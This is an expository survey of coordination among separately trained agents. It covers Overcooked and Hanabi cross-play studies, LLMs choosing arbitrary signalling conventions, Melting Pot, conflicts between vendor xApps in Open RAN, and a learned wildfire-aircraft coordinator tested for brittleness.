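In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some agents in self-play, some in a population of other agents, and some with a model that imitated recorded human play. They recruited 60 people online, who each played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. Agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of those kinds in the remaining two kitchens.

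In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it waited there for soup while the human filled the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Clashing conventions could explain these failures, but so could unfamiliar situations. An agent that has never seen soup in the bottom pot may not know what to do next, and broader training would fix that without any agreement between owners. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility but thought it unlikely, because agents trained in a population had the same trouble, as did a planning program that can calculate a move from any state. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a later study with 25 people, found that 2,349 of 5,000 observations from the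 ring-shaped kitchen probably belonged to one particular convention. That is slightly under half, so both explanations remained plausible.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates the two explanations with two toy games. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice sees a pet and Bob must guess which it is. She can signal with a light, but nothing in the game determines whether "on" means cat or dog, so strangers need to avoid the signal and use an action that lowers their score but lets Bob see the pet. In the button game, Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always work out the answer, whichever button she presses. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because they had learned only the bulbs that their own partner lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random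 scored perfectly with everyone.

To test Overcooked itself, Gessler and colleagues trained ten teams, ran games between members of different teams, and saved every tenth state. Each team then continued training in self-play, starting its episodes from these saved states. The researchers repeated this ten times. No agent trained with a stranger, so any improvement should come from familiarity with the states that strangers create.

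| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | With added states: self-play / cross-play | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 | 2, 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 | 0, 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 | 118, 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 | 61, 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 | 104, 44 |

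Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar states and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination. Their objection was a good one, but the figures support a more moderate conclusion. Added states removed almost the whole gap in Forced Coordination, more than half of it in Counter Circuit and about 40% in Coordination Ring. Carroll and colleagues saw agents stick to one direction in Coordination Ring, so some of the remaining gap there may well come from a real clash of conventions. All ten teams also drew on the same store of saved states, which could have made their habits more similar.

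Gessler and colleagues then built new kitchens in which added states should not be enough for separately trained agents to coordinate. In one kitchen, only one cook can see which recipe to make, but the cooks can give up points to reveal it to both. Self-play teams avoided this penalty by inventing signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 with their own partners but −55 in cross-play, where separately trained partners often served the wrong dish. Added states raised the cross-play score only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. The best method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent to work with many self-play agents and earlier versions of them. It scored 46 in cross-play, but only 64 with its own partner.

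With added states, cross-play scores were still negative in four of the six new kitchens. In the other two, a cook's choice of ingredient reveals the recipe. Added states raised the score from 36 to 112 in the simpler of these two and from 40 to 60 in the other, so even a test designed around conventions partly measured unfamiliarity. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported better results with strangers, including people, when training varied the situations agents meet instead of relying mainly on a wider variety of partners.

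### Choosing the strangers

Ordinary cross-play pairs agents that share a training method and usually the same code, whereas separate companies would each write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in code matter by creating 22 versions of Other-Play and training eight teams with each on Yokai. They discarded the 11 versions whose teams scored below 5 in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 when agents were trained with the same version and 4.85 when they were trained with different versions. The result is encouraging for owners who agree on a method, but one research group wrote all the versions, so the study could not capture every way separate companies might interpret the same instructions.

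If owners have not agreed on a training method, they need a harder test than ordinary cross-play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) separately defines *inter-algorithm cross-play*, in which the partners are trained by different methods. The self-play and Other-Play agents in the lever game would fail this test completely, because they never choose the same lever as each other.

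Testers can also keep a set of partners hidden from developers. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained agents to stand in for human Hanabi players, using more than 100,000 two-player games from one website, then refined them with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from human play. Developers can play with these stand-ins only through an online service, must register each evaluation in advance and get 1,000 games, so they cannot tune an agent to these partners by trial and error.

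The two stand-ins for two-player games averaged 22.76 when paired with copies of themselves. The best entrant trained without human games, *Off-Belief Learning*, scored 21.04. It teaches an agent to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, and so to ignore any secret meaning. Fictitious Co-Play scored 14.01, Other-Play 13.91 and plain self-play 10.16. Other-Play's median score was 19, far above its average, because it usually played well but sometimes failed badly. The average alone would hide this pattern, which matters if a single failure could do serious harm.

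All the recorded games followed the conventions of one community of players. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that these conventions are a loose collection of techniques that leave room for many styles. Even so, an agent with different but equally good conventions would score poorly, and the score would not show whether it could have coordinated with people outside that community.

Language models have a similar problem even without training on the game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave models from several developers a written description of the cat-and-dog game and told them that they would play with strangers. A correct guess earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so a signal that Bob misread half the time would earn nothing on average. Revealing the animal deducted 5 points but guaranteed a net gain of 5. Gemini 3 Pro still used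 the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each described its choice as the usual or natural one.

More capable models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B chose the safe option, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose it more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues added a short principle to every model's instructions telling it to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently revealed the animal. The same principle made them too cautious in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played.

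Real systems often contain a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a carmaker that cannot know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The paper's test suite, Melting Pot, has more than 80 scenarios for two to sixteen players. Developers first train their agents in a simulated world for as long as they like. Testers then put some of these agents into the same world with a *background population*, a group of agents they have never encountered, and allow no further training. The main score is the average reward of the developers' agents.

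In *visitor* scenarios, the background population is in the majority, so newcomers must fit in with its habits. In *resident* scenarios, the developers' agents are in the majority and must cope with a few strangers. A third kind fills every place with copies of one policy. This exposes a policy that does well only because others do the work, such as one that picks berries while its neighbours clean the river the berries depend on. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped less well with new situations than agents trained on their own reward, so a shared reward does not guarantee that agents will work well with outsiders.

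*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the simulated world, so only the other individuals are new. But new individuals also create unfamiliar states, as in Overcooked, so a low score may come from the unfamiliar partners or the unfamiliar states. A high score applies only to the kinds of partner the testers thought to include. The main score also leaves out the background agents' rewards, so a carmaker's fleet could pass the test while making traffic worse for everyone else. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring those rewards separately.

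## Control software from several vendors in one mobile network

A mobile operator knows which control programs will share its network because it installs them, unlike the carmaker in Melting Pot's example, which cannot know who else will be on the road. But the operator buys these programs from companies that developed them separately, so it may run a combination that no one has tried before.

### How Open RAN works

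A phone connects to a mobile network through the *radio access network* (RAN), the base stations and the software that controls them. Operators traditionally bought both from one supplier. *Open RAN* divides the network into parts that different companies can supply. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, a consortium of equipment makers, operators, integrators and academic partners, publishes specifications for the interfaces between the parts. Much of the control moves into a *RAN Intelligent Controller*, a platform on which the operator installs applications from several vendors.

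There are two such controllers. One hosts *xApps*, which act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the other hosts *rApps*, which act at intervals longer than a second. Both kinds of application receive measurements from the base stations, such as how much data each phone is getting, and send back settings, such as transmission power or which base station should serve each phone. One application might spread phones evenly across base stations while another reduces energy use. Some applications follow fixed rules, and others are policies trained by reinforcement learning.

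Such a network has most of the traits of a system of systems. Its applications can operate independently; a load balancer, for example, works with or without an energy saver. The network keeps evolving as vendors release updates and operators add or remove applications. Its base stations are spread over a city and exchange information with the controllers. Together, the applications can also behave in ways that no single application does.

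The applications have only partial managerial independence. Separate companies design and train them, often without revealing how they work, but one operator decides which to install and can switch any of them off. That authority makes joint testing possible in principle, but *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors rarely test their xApps together and that an accurate simulator for every combination would be costly.

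### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN ALLIANCE distinguishes three types of conflict, which Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, define as follows:

- In a *direct conflict*, two applications control the same parameter. For example, one assigns a phone to the least busy base station and the other assigns it to the station with the strongest signal.
- In an *indirect conflict*, they control different parameters that have an observable effect on each other or on the same performance measure. Wadud (2024) cites the ALLIANCE's own example, in which one application tilts an antenna and another changes the signal comparison that triggers a handover. Both actions move the boundary at which phones switch base stations.
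- In an *implicit conflict*, they also control different parameters, but the connection between them cannot be observed. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, one application assigned phones to base stations and the other set transmission power. Each kept total power within a budget when it ran alone. Together, the first could crowd phones onto one station and the second could respond by raising that station's power, which broke the budget.

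Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on what engineers know about the network, so a conflict can change type once someone documents the connection. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Wadud argues that some studies mislabel cases like the antenna example as implicit, and that this undermines their methods for detecting and resolving conflicts.

Many direct conflicts arise because the applications have different goals, but the power-budget example is closer to a coordination failure. Both applications were trained to give users good service within the same budget, so a shared reward would probably not have prevented the problem.

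### Two applications and 50 resource blocks

A base station divides its radio capacity into *resource blocks*, which it can reserve for different types of service. Brach del Prever and colleagues ran their main experiment on a radio emulator that reproduced conditions in part of Rome. One base station served six phones and had 50 blocks to share among three services. A throughput application reserved many blocks for broadband, and an energy-saving application reserved about five.

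With the throughput application alone, the median broadband speed was about 4 megabits per second. When both applications ran, the allocation swung back and forth and the speed fell by about half. The network also used more blocks than it did with the energy saver alone, so neither application achieved its purpose.

The size of the loss is uncertain. A later table in the same paper gives a 31.8% fall in throughput for what appears to be the same pair, with 26% fewer blocks for broadband. The summary gives a figure of up to 30%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Two applications with similar goals did less harm when they ran together, but broadband still received 8.6% fewer blocks and lost 16.4% of its throughput.

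Whether this counts as a failure depends on which service the test oracle measures. The pair that reduced broadband performance by 16.4% also gave the urgent-message service 51% more blocks and shortened its queue by 84%.

None of the applications behind these figures was a learned policy. Four times a second, each drew a new allocation at random from a bell curve around its own fixed average, and each new command overwrote the one before. In an eight-minute run, one application stayed active while its partner changed every two minutes. The swings were larger when the two averages were further apart. The experiment is good evidence that overwriting is harmful, but it does not show how learned policies react to each other.

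### Deciding what to install

PACIFISTA is also the name of the procedure that Brach del Prever and colleagues propose for finding conflicts before deployment. It has four steps:

1. *Profile each application.* The operator runs it alone in a sandbox, meaning a simulator, an emulator or an isolated part of the network. The result is a set of curves showing how often the application chose each setting and how often each level of performance occurred. Every operating condition, such as a particular number of phones and amount of traffic, needs its own profile.
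2. *Build graphs.* Lines connect each application to the parameters it controls, and each parameter to the performance measures and other parameters it affects. Two applications connected to one parameter have a direct conflict. If their separate parameters lead to one performance measure, they may interfere with each other there.
3. *Score the severity.* For each performance measure, the program compares the two applications' cumulative curves F₁ and F₂, which give the share of observations at or below each value x. It computes D = √[(1/L) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx], where L is the range of values. D is 0 for identical curves and at most 1. The average over the chosen measures is the severity score.
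4. *Choose what to install.* The operator sets a tolerance and ranks the applications by priority. The program first accepts those with no conflicts, then goes through the rest in order of priority. It accepts an application only if its severity score with every application already accepted is within the tolerance.

The distances between the throughput application and the energy saver were 0.41 for throughput and 0.78 for queue length, which average to about 0.59. The throughput application and its most similar partner scored 0.21. At a tolerance of 0.25, those two could run together, but the energy saver could not join them. At a tolerance of 0.5, four of the five applications could run together.

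The method's results can only be as accurate as its profiles. Brach del Prever and colleagues found that a profile built from 3,000 samples differed by less than 0.02 from one built from more than 60,000, measured by the largest vertical gap between the two curves. That is accurate enough for typical behaviour, but a profile with that error could miss a damaging action that the application takes 1% of the time.

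Scoring applications in pairs also leaves out larger groups. Ten applications form 45 pairs but 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and three applications together could exceed a limit that no pair of them exceeds. The procedure allows testers to run several applications together and treat them as one, but this requires the joint testing that the profiles were meant to reduce.

### Whether solo profiles predict joint behaviour

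A severity score measures how differently two applications behave when each runs alone, not how well they work together. Suppose two vendors sell identical load balancers. Each detects a crowded base station next to an empty one and moves half of the phones across, so together they move all of the phones and crowd the second station instead. The graph would show that both control the same parameter, but the severity score would be zero because their profiles would be identical.

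The PACIFISTA study used three learned applications that several of the same researchers had trained for an earlier study with PPO, the method also used for the Hanabi agents with extra randomness. All three had the same goals, but one controlled how the base station scheduled transmissions, another controlled how it allocated blocks, and the third controlled both. The two that allocated blocks had similar profiles, and their throughput curves differed by at most 0.14. Brach del Prever and colleagues conclude that applications with similar aims tend to conflict little. But they compared profiles from separate runs and did not report whether running the learned applications together reduced performance. In the climbing game, agents with exactly the same reward still settled on poor combinations of actions.

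*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested the assumption more directly. The researchers predicted how an energy saver and a throughput application would behave together by mixing the curves each produced alone, weighted by how often each acts. If one application acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the first has a weight of 5/6. They then ran the two together and compared the results with the prediction.

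These applications were not described as learned either, but they affected each other slightly. Each raised or lowered the current allocation by three blocks, so its next setting depended on the allocation the other had left. The table shows the largest vertical gap between curves, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Gap between the two solo curves | Gap between prediction and joint run, in three timing set-ups |
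|---|---|---|
| Resource blocks | 0.99 | 0.21, 0.45, 0.29 |
| Throughput | 0.34 | 0.09, 0.17, 0.08 |
| Queue length | 0.13 | 0.18, 0.26, 0.28 |

The throughput predictions were fairly good. The worst prediction, at 0.45, was for resource blocks when the energy saver acted five times as often as its partner. The energy saver guaranteed enough capacity to meet demand and moved in small steps, so the network rarely reached the low allocations in the solo profile.

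The queue figures are more of a problem, although Brach del Prever and colleagues describe the predictions as close overall. A mixture of two curves always lies between them. The solo curves were at most 0.13 apart and the joint result was at least 0.18 from the prediction, so no choice of weights could have matched the joint result. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of this. On a measure based on the area between the curves, the queue predictions were off by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy may fall when applications react strongly to each other. This is likely with learned policies, because they respond to the state of the network, which their partners keep changing.

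Fang and colleagues prove that solo data cannot settle the question in general. They write the next state of the network as a sum:

s′ = f₀(s, e) + f_A(s, e, a_A) + f_B(s, e, a_B) + f_AB(s, e, a_A, a_B) + noise

Here s is the current state, e stands for outside influences such as phone movement, and a_A and a_B are the actions of applications A and B. f₀ is what happens when both applications use their default settings, and f_A and f_B are the effects each has alone. The interaction term f_AB is the remainder, which is zero whenever either application uses its default.

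In a solo run, one application always uses its default, so the interaction term never appears in the data. For example, two applications might each raise throughput by 10% when run alone. Together they might raise it by 20% or cut it in half, and no amount of solo data could distinguish the two cases. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how large the interaction can be, drawn from another source such as the physics of radio or a joint test.

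Data recorded from each xApp running alone can still help testers find likely conflicts. Fang and colleagues trained pairs of xApps separately with PPO, recorded each one alone, and built models that imitated the policies and the network. They used a generative model to propose starting conditions and phone movements likely to cause a conflict, avoiding situations in which the imitation models' outputs differed. They then ran both real policies in a simulator to check the proposals.

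Of the 20 highest-ranked proposals, 75% to 91% caused a conflict, depending on the type of conflict and the simulator, compared with 5.5% to 12% for random search. The rate fell to 37% to 52% for the top 50. The researchers had adjusted their definitions of conflict to make random search find one about 10% of the time, so these rates do not measure how often real networks fail.

The search works despite the proof because many conflicts are visible in the actions. If two policies give opposite commands in the same state, separate recordings are enough to predict a direct conflict. The search can also find combinations of actions that break a known rule, such as a power budget. It helps less when the harm comes from an unknown interaction, because testers have to specify in advance what counts as a conflict. If the search finds no conflicts, that does not show that the pair is safe.

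In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) also ran learned policies together in simulation. They trained two xApps separately with A2C, another reinforcement-learning method. The pair performed worse when both acted at once than when a scheduler decided which of them should act. This test is the mobile-network equivalent of cross-play in Hanabi, but a result from one pair is weak evidence of how other vendors' applications would perform.

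### What each remedy requires of vendors

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle conflicts when an operator wants to use both applications. These methods differ mainly in how much the vendors have to cooperate.

| Remedy | What vendors must provide | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Team learning | Joint training, with each application's intended actions shared | Arrange a common training environment |
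| Distillation | Applications whose inputs and outputs the operator can record | Train, test and maintain a new policy |
| Scheduling | Finished applications that can be switched on and off | Train or configure the scheduler |
| Dropping or reversing actions | Finished applications | Monitor performance and decide whose action to cancel |

In *team learning*, xApps train together and share their intended actions (*Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, 2025). This addresses the cause of the problem most directly, and the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) reports research in which cooperative learning clearly outperformed independent training. But it requires the most from vendors, who would have to bring competing products into one training environment. They might also have to retrain them when a vendor releases an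 update or the operator buys another application.

*Distillation* replaces several applications with one policy that imitates them. Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xApp Distillation*, tried it with two learned xApps. Both could move phones between base stations, and one also allocated resource blocks while the other set transmission power. The researchers trained the xApps separately, ran each in the network where the final policy would operate, and recorded its observations and actions. They trained a new neural network to reproduce those actions and control all three settings. The operator does not need access to the original applications' code or training data.

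In a simulated city, the distilled policy had 83.3% fewer outages than the team-trained xApps when the required speed was 10 megabits per second. At 50 megabits per second, it had a third fewer than the separately trained xApps. The comparison may be unfair to team learning, because a rule applied to both pairs of xApps discarded one xApp's action when the two directly conflicted. Agents that have learned to work together may do badly if the network keeps discarding one agent's actions.

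Distilling two xApps into a single policy stops them from issuing opposite commands. Erdol and colleagues say this eliminates conflicts between xApps, but the policy's settings could still work badly together, because it learned block allocation from one xApp and power control from the other, each recorded while running alone. The operator also becomes responsible for a policy that neither vendor has tested, and would probably need to repeat the distillation after a major update.

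A *scheduler* leaves the original xApps unchanged and decides which of them should act at a given time. Cinemre and colleagues' scheduler required no retraining of the xApps, outperformed running either one alone, and did best when it had additional baseline xApps to choose from. Scheduling suits vendors who will share only the finished product, but the scheduler has to learn when each xApp is useful, and an update to an xApp may make what it learned out of date.

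The simplest approach is to cancel actions at run time. According to Erdol and colleagues, the O-RAN ALLIANCE's scheme applies one application's command and ignores the other's in a direct conflict. For an indirect conflict, the network monitors performance after an action and restores the previous setting if performance gets worse. Vendors need to do almost nothing, but users may experience the failure before the system corrects it. The restored setting may also no longer suit the network, because phones have moved and traffic has changed.

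It can be hard to tell which action to reverse. In the system that *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes, when performance drops, a detector finds the parameter that an application changed most recently and checks it against a database of known relationships. If two changes together caused the drop, the latest one is not necessarily the one to undo. Implicit conflicts are even harder to diagnose because the database lacks the relevant relationship. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) defines implicit conflicts by this missing relationship, but its method starts only after another part of the system has detected a conflict.

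Some conflicts are not worth correcting. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated four xApps and estimated the costs and benefits of acting on each conflict. Their system postponed action on 66.8% of conflicts, corrected 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. Its average net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening, but its total benefit may have been lower. If only the corrected conflicts count as interventions, the total was about 77% of that from always intervening (3.9 × 19.8%).

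Checks before installation and run-time methods can complement each other. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) points out that PACIFISTA determines which applications may run together but does not select between their individual commands at run time. An operator could use solo profiles to rule out obviously bad combinations, test the rest in a simulator, and keep a run-time method for conflicts the simulator missed.

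Industry standards are still at an early stage. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) announced the group's first technical report on conflicts between xApps and a first test specification for rApps, which contained only one test procedure, for service registration. A first report on managing conflicts at the rApp interface followed in July 2026, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026). It covers use cases, open issues, possible solutions and recommendations. For now, only the operator knows which applications will run together, so the operator is responsible for joint testing unless a contract assigns it to another party.

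## A learned coordinator for firefighting aircraft

One remedy for clashes between separately trained policies is to let only one policy learn and give it authority over everything else. The Open RAN scheduler does this in a small way when it decides which vendor's application may act. *Brittle by Design*, an October 2026 study from Virginia Tech, goes further by having one learned coordinator assign tactics to ten firefighting aircraft that follow fixed rules. Because the coordinator is the only learner, no partner can change its own policy or bring a conflicting convention. The study can therefore isolate *brittleness*, the loss of performance under conditions absent from training, from any interaction between learners.

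### Ten aircraft and one coordinator

The researchers used a wildfire simulator from the German Aerospace Center. The simulated fleet has five seaplanes and five electric aircraft that take off vertically. A seaplane carries 1,300 kg of water or other suppressant and can fly for seven hours, but it needs a long stretch of open water to refill. An electric aircraft carries 360 kg and can fly for 27 minutes on a charge, but it can refill at a pond close to the fire.

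Every ten minutes, the coordinator assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics. A tactic sets what to protect (houses, water sources or dry vegetation, for example), how to follow the fire as it moves, and how to drop the water. With ten aircraft, there are about two trillion (17^10) possible joint assignments at each step. Each aircraft then picks its own target with a fixed formula that differs between seaplanes and electric aircraft. The study counts this as managerial independence, since a federal agency might own the seaplanes and a state the electric aircraft. This independence is limited because every aircraft always follows its assigned tactic.

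A run ends when the fleet has put the fire out, when the fire crosses the edge of a map 10 km square, or after 24 hours. The score is

1 − ¼ (burnt area + cost + emissions + casualties) − escape

Each of the four kinds of damage is a fraction of the worst possible in that scenario, and the last term is 1 if the fire left the map and 0 otherwise. A fire contained early scores close to 1 and an escaped fire scores zero or less, so a policy's mean score depends mostly on how many fires escape. The coordinator's reward at each step is the change in this score.

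The researchers trained one coordinator only on Palisades, a recreation of the January 2025 wildfire in coastal California, and another only on a hypothetical fire near a small town in the Pyrenees. Each trained with PPO on 150,000 simulated fires, which started at random points within an area of 4 square kilometres. The researchers then froze the policies and tested them all on the same 1,000 fires per scenario, so that no policy got easier fires than another.

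They also ran two baselines on these fires. One gave each aircraft a new random tactic every ten minutes. The other was a fixed rule that sent the electric aircraft to protect water sources and the seaplanes to protect urban areas.

### From an easy fire to a hard one

| Source of tactics | Palisades fires contained | Pyrenees fires contained |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator trained on Palisades | 98.1% | 6.2% |
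| Coordinator trained on the Pyrenees | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% |

The coordinator trained in Palisades let 19 of 1,000 fires escape there, while random tactics let 121 escape. In the Pyrenees, it contained 62 fires and random tactics contained 55, and the difference in their mean scores could easily have been due to chance. Its mean score there was significantly worse than the fixed rule's. The Palisades results showed no sign that it would perform so poorly in the Pyrenees.

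Transfer in the other direction went much better. The coordinator trained on the Pyrenees achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain over random tactics in Palisades (7.6 of 10.2 percentage points). Under it, 45 fires still escaped, more than twice as many as under the local coordinator. The loss from transfer looks real, because the study's paired test found a gap of 0.029 in mean score (p = 0.0012), although the difference is described as non-significant at one point in the text.

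The researchers suggest that Palisades was too easy for the coordinator to learn much from. Random tactics contain 88% of the fires there, so few training runs reward a better choice. This is plausible, although they did not test it directly. The scenario label in the coordinator's inputs may be a smaller cause, because the coordinator trained on Palisades had never seen the Pyrenees label. The other coordinator had the same problem in Palisades and coped, so the label is probably not the main explanation. Retraining without it would be an easy check.

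The size of the Pyrenees fires, which may have been too big for ten aircraft whatever the tactics, is probably not the full explanation. In a test there with cooler, damper and calmer weather, random tactics had a mean score of 0.175, the fixed rule scored 0.265, and the coordinator trained in the Pyrenees scored 0.359. The coordinator trained on Palisades scored only 0.196. Better tactics would have helped in many of these fires, but the Palisades coordinator did not find them.

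It is unclear how good the best coordinator is, because the researchers had no near-optimal plan to compare it with, like the one in the maintenance study. They attribute most of the remaining escapes to the size of the fleet, but some of the 845 Pyrenees fires that got past the local coordinator may have been containable. The fixed rule is also a weak baseline, since it did no better than random tactics in Palisades. The researchers acknowledge that it is a single static rule, not a validated model of what experienced commanders do.

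The study also reports only one training run for each of these coordinators, so its significance tests account for random variation in the fires but not in training. The collapse in the Pyrenees is so large that a different random seed probably would not reverse it, but a different seed would be more likely to reverse the 0.029 gap in Palisades.

### Training on both scenarios

The researchers trained a third coordinator on both scenarios at once, with the same total of 150,000 fires. Half of the 128 parallel simulations ran Palisades and half ran the Pyrenees. They then tested all the policies on the Greek island of Salamis, a scenario none of the coordinators had trained on. The table gives mean scores.

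| Source of tactics | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The jointly trained coordinator matched each specialist in the scenario that specialist was trained on, although it had seen fewer fires there. It averaged 0.495 over both training scenarios combined, slightly but significantly higher than the 0.480 of the coordinator trained on the Pyrenees. For an operator who does not know where the next fire will start, joint training removed the worst failure without reducing performance in either scenario.

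The order of training mattered too. When the researchers trained a coordinator on 75,000 Palisades fires and then 75,000 Pyrenees fires, it scored 0.941 in Palisades, about the same as the coordinator that had never trained there. The researchers suspect that it partly forgot the first scenario while learning the second. Starting with only 25,000 Palisades fires and doing the rest of the training in the Pyrenees raised the Palisades score just to 0.948. A coordinator updated only on the latest fire could lose earlier skills in the same way, so tests after every update should include the old scenarios.

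On Salamis, the coordinator trained on Palisades did worse than random tactics, while the jointly trained one had the highest score. The second result is encouraging, but it comes from only one new location.

### New ignition points and new weather

Brittleness can also arise within a single scenario. The researchers retrained the Pyrenees coordinator with every fire starting at the same point. Its mean score was 0.927 on fires from that point and −0.069 when the starting point varied. The second score still beat both baselines, so some of what it had learned carried over. But a tester who reused the training setup would have seen a nearly perfect coordinator, and the tests would have looked varied because the wind still changed from run to run.

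The weather tests are harder to interpret. In the adverse version, the researchers made the air 5 °C hotter, cut relative humidity by 10 percentage points and increased the daily wind by 20%. In Palisades, the jointly trained coordinator's mean score fell from 0.973 to 0.380. The fixed rule has no training to overfit, yet its score fell further, from 0.853 to 0.148. The adverse weather made the fires harder for both methods, so the coordinator's drop alone doesn't show that it is brittle. Its lead over the better baseline grew from 0.113 to 0.232.

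In mild weather, every policy in Palisades, including random tactics, scored between 0.995 and 0.996, so a demonstration on such a day would not show how good the coordinator is. When adverse weather made the Pyrenees fires almost impossible to contain, the best coordinators' lead shrank to 0.039. Testers therefore need a baseline in every condition they try, and they learn most from fires that only good tactics can contain.

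### Managers that cannot give orders

The firefighting coordinator can tell every aircraft what to do, but many systems of systems have no one with that authority. Qiliang Chen and Babak Heydari of Northeastern University have studied learned managers that change the agents' circumstances and leave each agent to choose its own actions.

In *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems* (Chen and Heydari, 2024), the manager controls which agents interact. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two cooperators lose 0.5 points each, and two defectors lose 3 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 4 and the defector loses nothing.

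The larger version has 20 agents. Each begins at random as a cooperator or a defector, and each pair has a 50% chance of starting with a link. The game then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Every agent plays with all the agents it has links to and adds up its points.
2. The manager adds or removes one link. It may not split the network into separate pieces.
3. With probability p, each agent looks at one neighbour's total from the last round. If that total is higher than its own, it copies the neighbour's type.

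Chen and Heydari trained the manager to maximise the whole group's points. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs, so the manager chooses a link in two stages, first the agent at one end and then the agent at the other. They trained the second stage first, with random choices for the first stage, then kept the second stage fixed while training the first. After training on 10,000 games, they tested the manager on 1,000 new ones. It beat both random changes and an ordinary learner that chose among all pairs at once, whether p was 0, 0.5 or 1. With 20 agents, the ordinary learner did little better than random changes.

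In one game with p = 0.5, the manager concentrated on cutting links between cooperators and defectors, because defection spreads along them. Three of the 13 original cooperators had defected by the middle of the game, but the other ten still cooperated at the end. In a game with p = 1, every cooperator had defected by the middle, because defection spread faster than the manager could contain it with one change per step.

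However, the manager can raise the group's score considerably by cutting links, even while cooperation disappears completely. No outcome in this game earns points, so the group loses points on every link, even one between two cooperators. A network of 20 defectors with 95 links, about the number at the start, would lose 570 points a step. With 20 links, about the number left at the end when p = 1, it would lose only 120. Testers who used the score alone as a test oracle could not tell a group that cooperates from one whose members barely deal with each other, so they would also need to count the cooperators.

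Another manager controls a resource, the links that let agents share what they see. In *Resource Governance in Networked Systems via Integrated Variational Autoencoders and Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Heydari (2024) gave ten agents with limited vision the job of spreading out over a set of landmarks. The manager decides which agents are linked, and each link carries a penalty of 0.1 per step. Ten agents have 45 possible links and so about 35 trillion possible networks. To make the choice manageable, the manager outputs ten numbers, which a separately trained decoder turns into a network. The manager learned to use many links in the first ten steps or so, when some agents could see nothing useful, and fewer after that.

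These agents had learned their own policies, which the framework fixes before the manager starts to train. This avoids non-stationarity, but it assumes that no owner will retrain an agent later.

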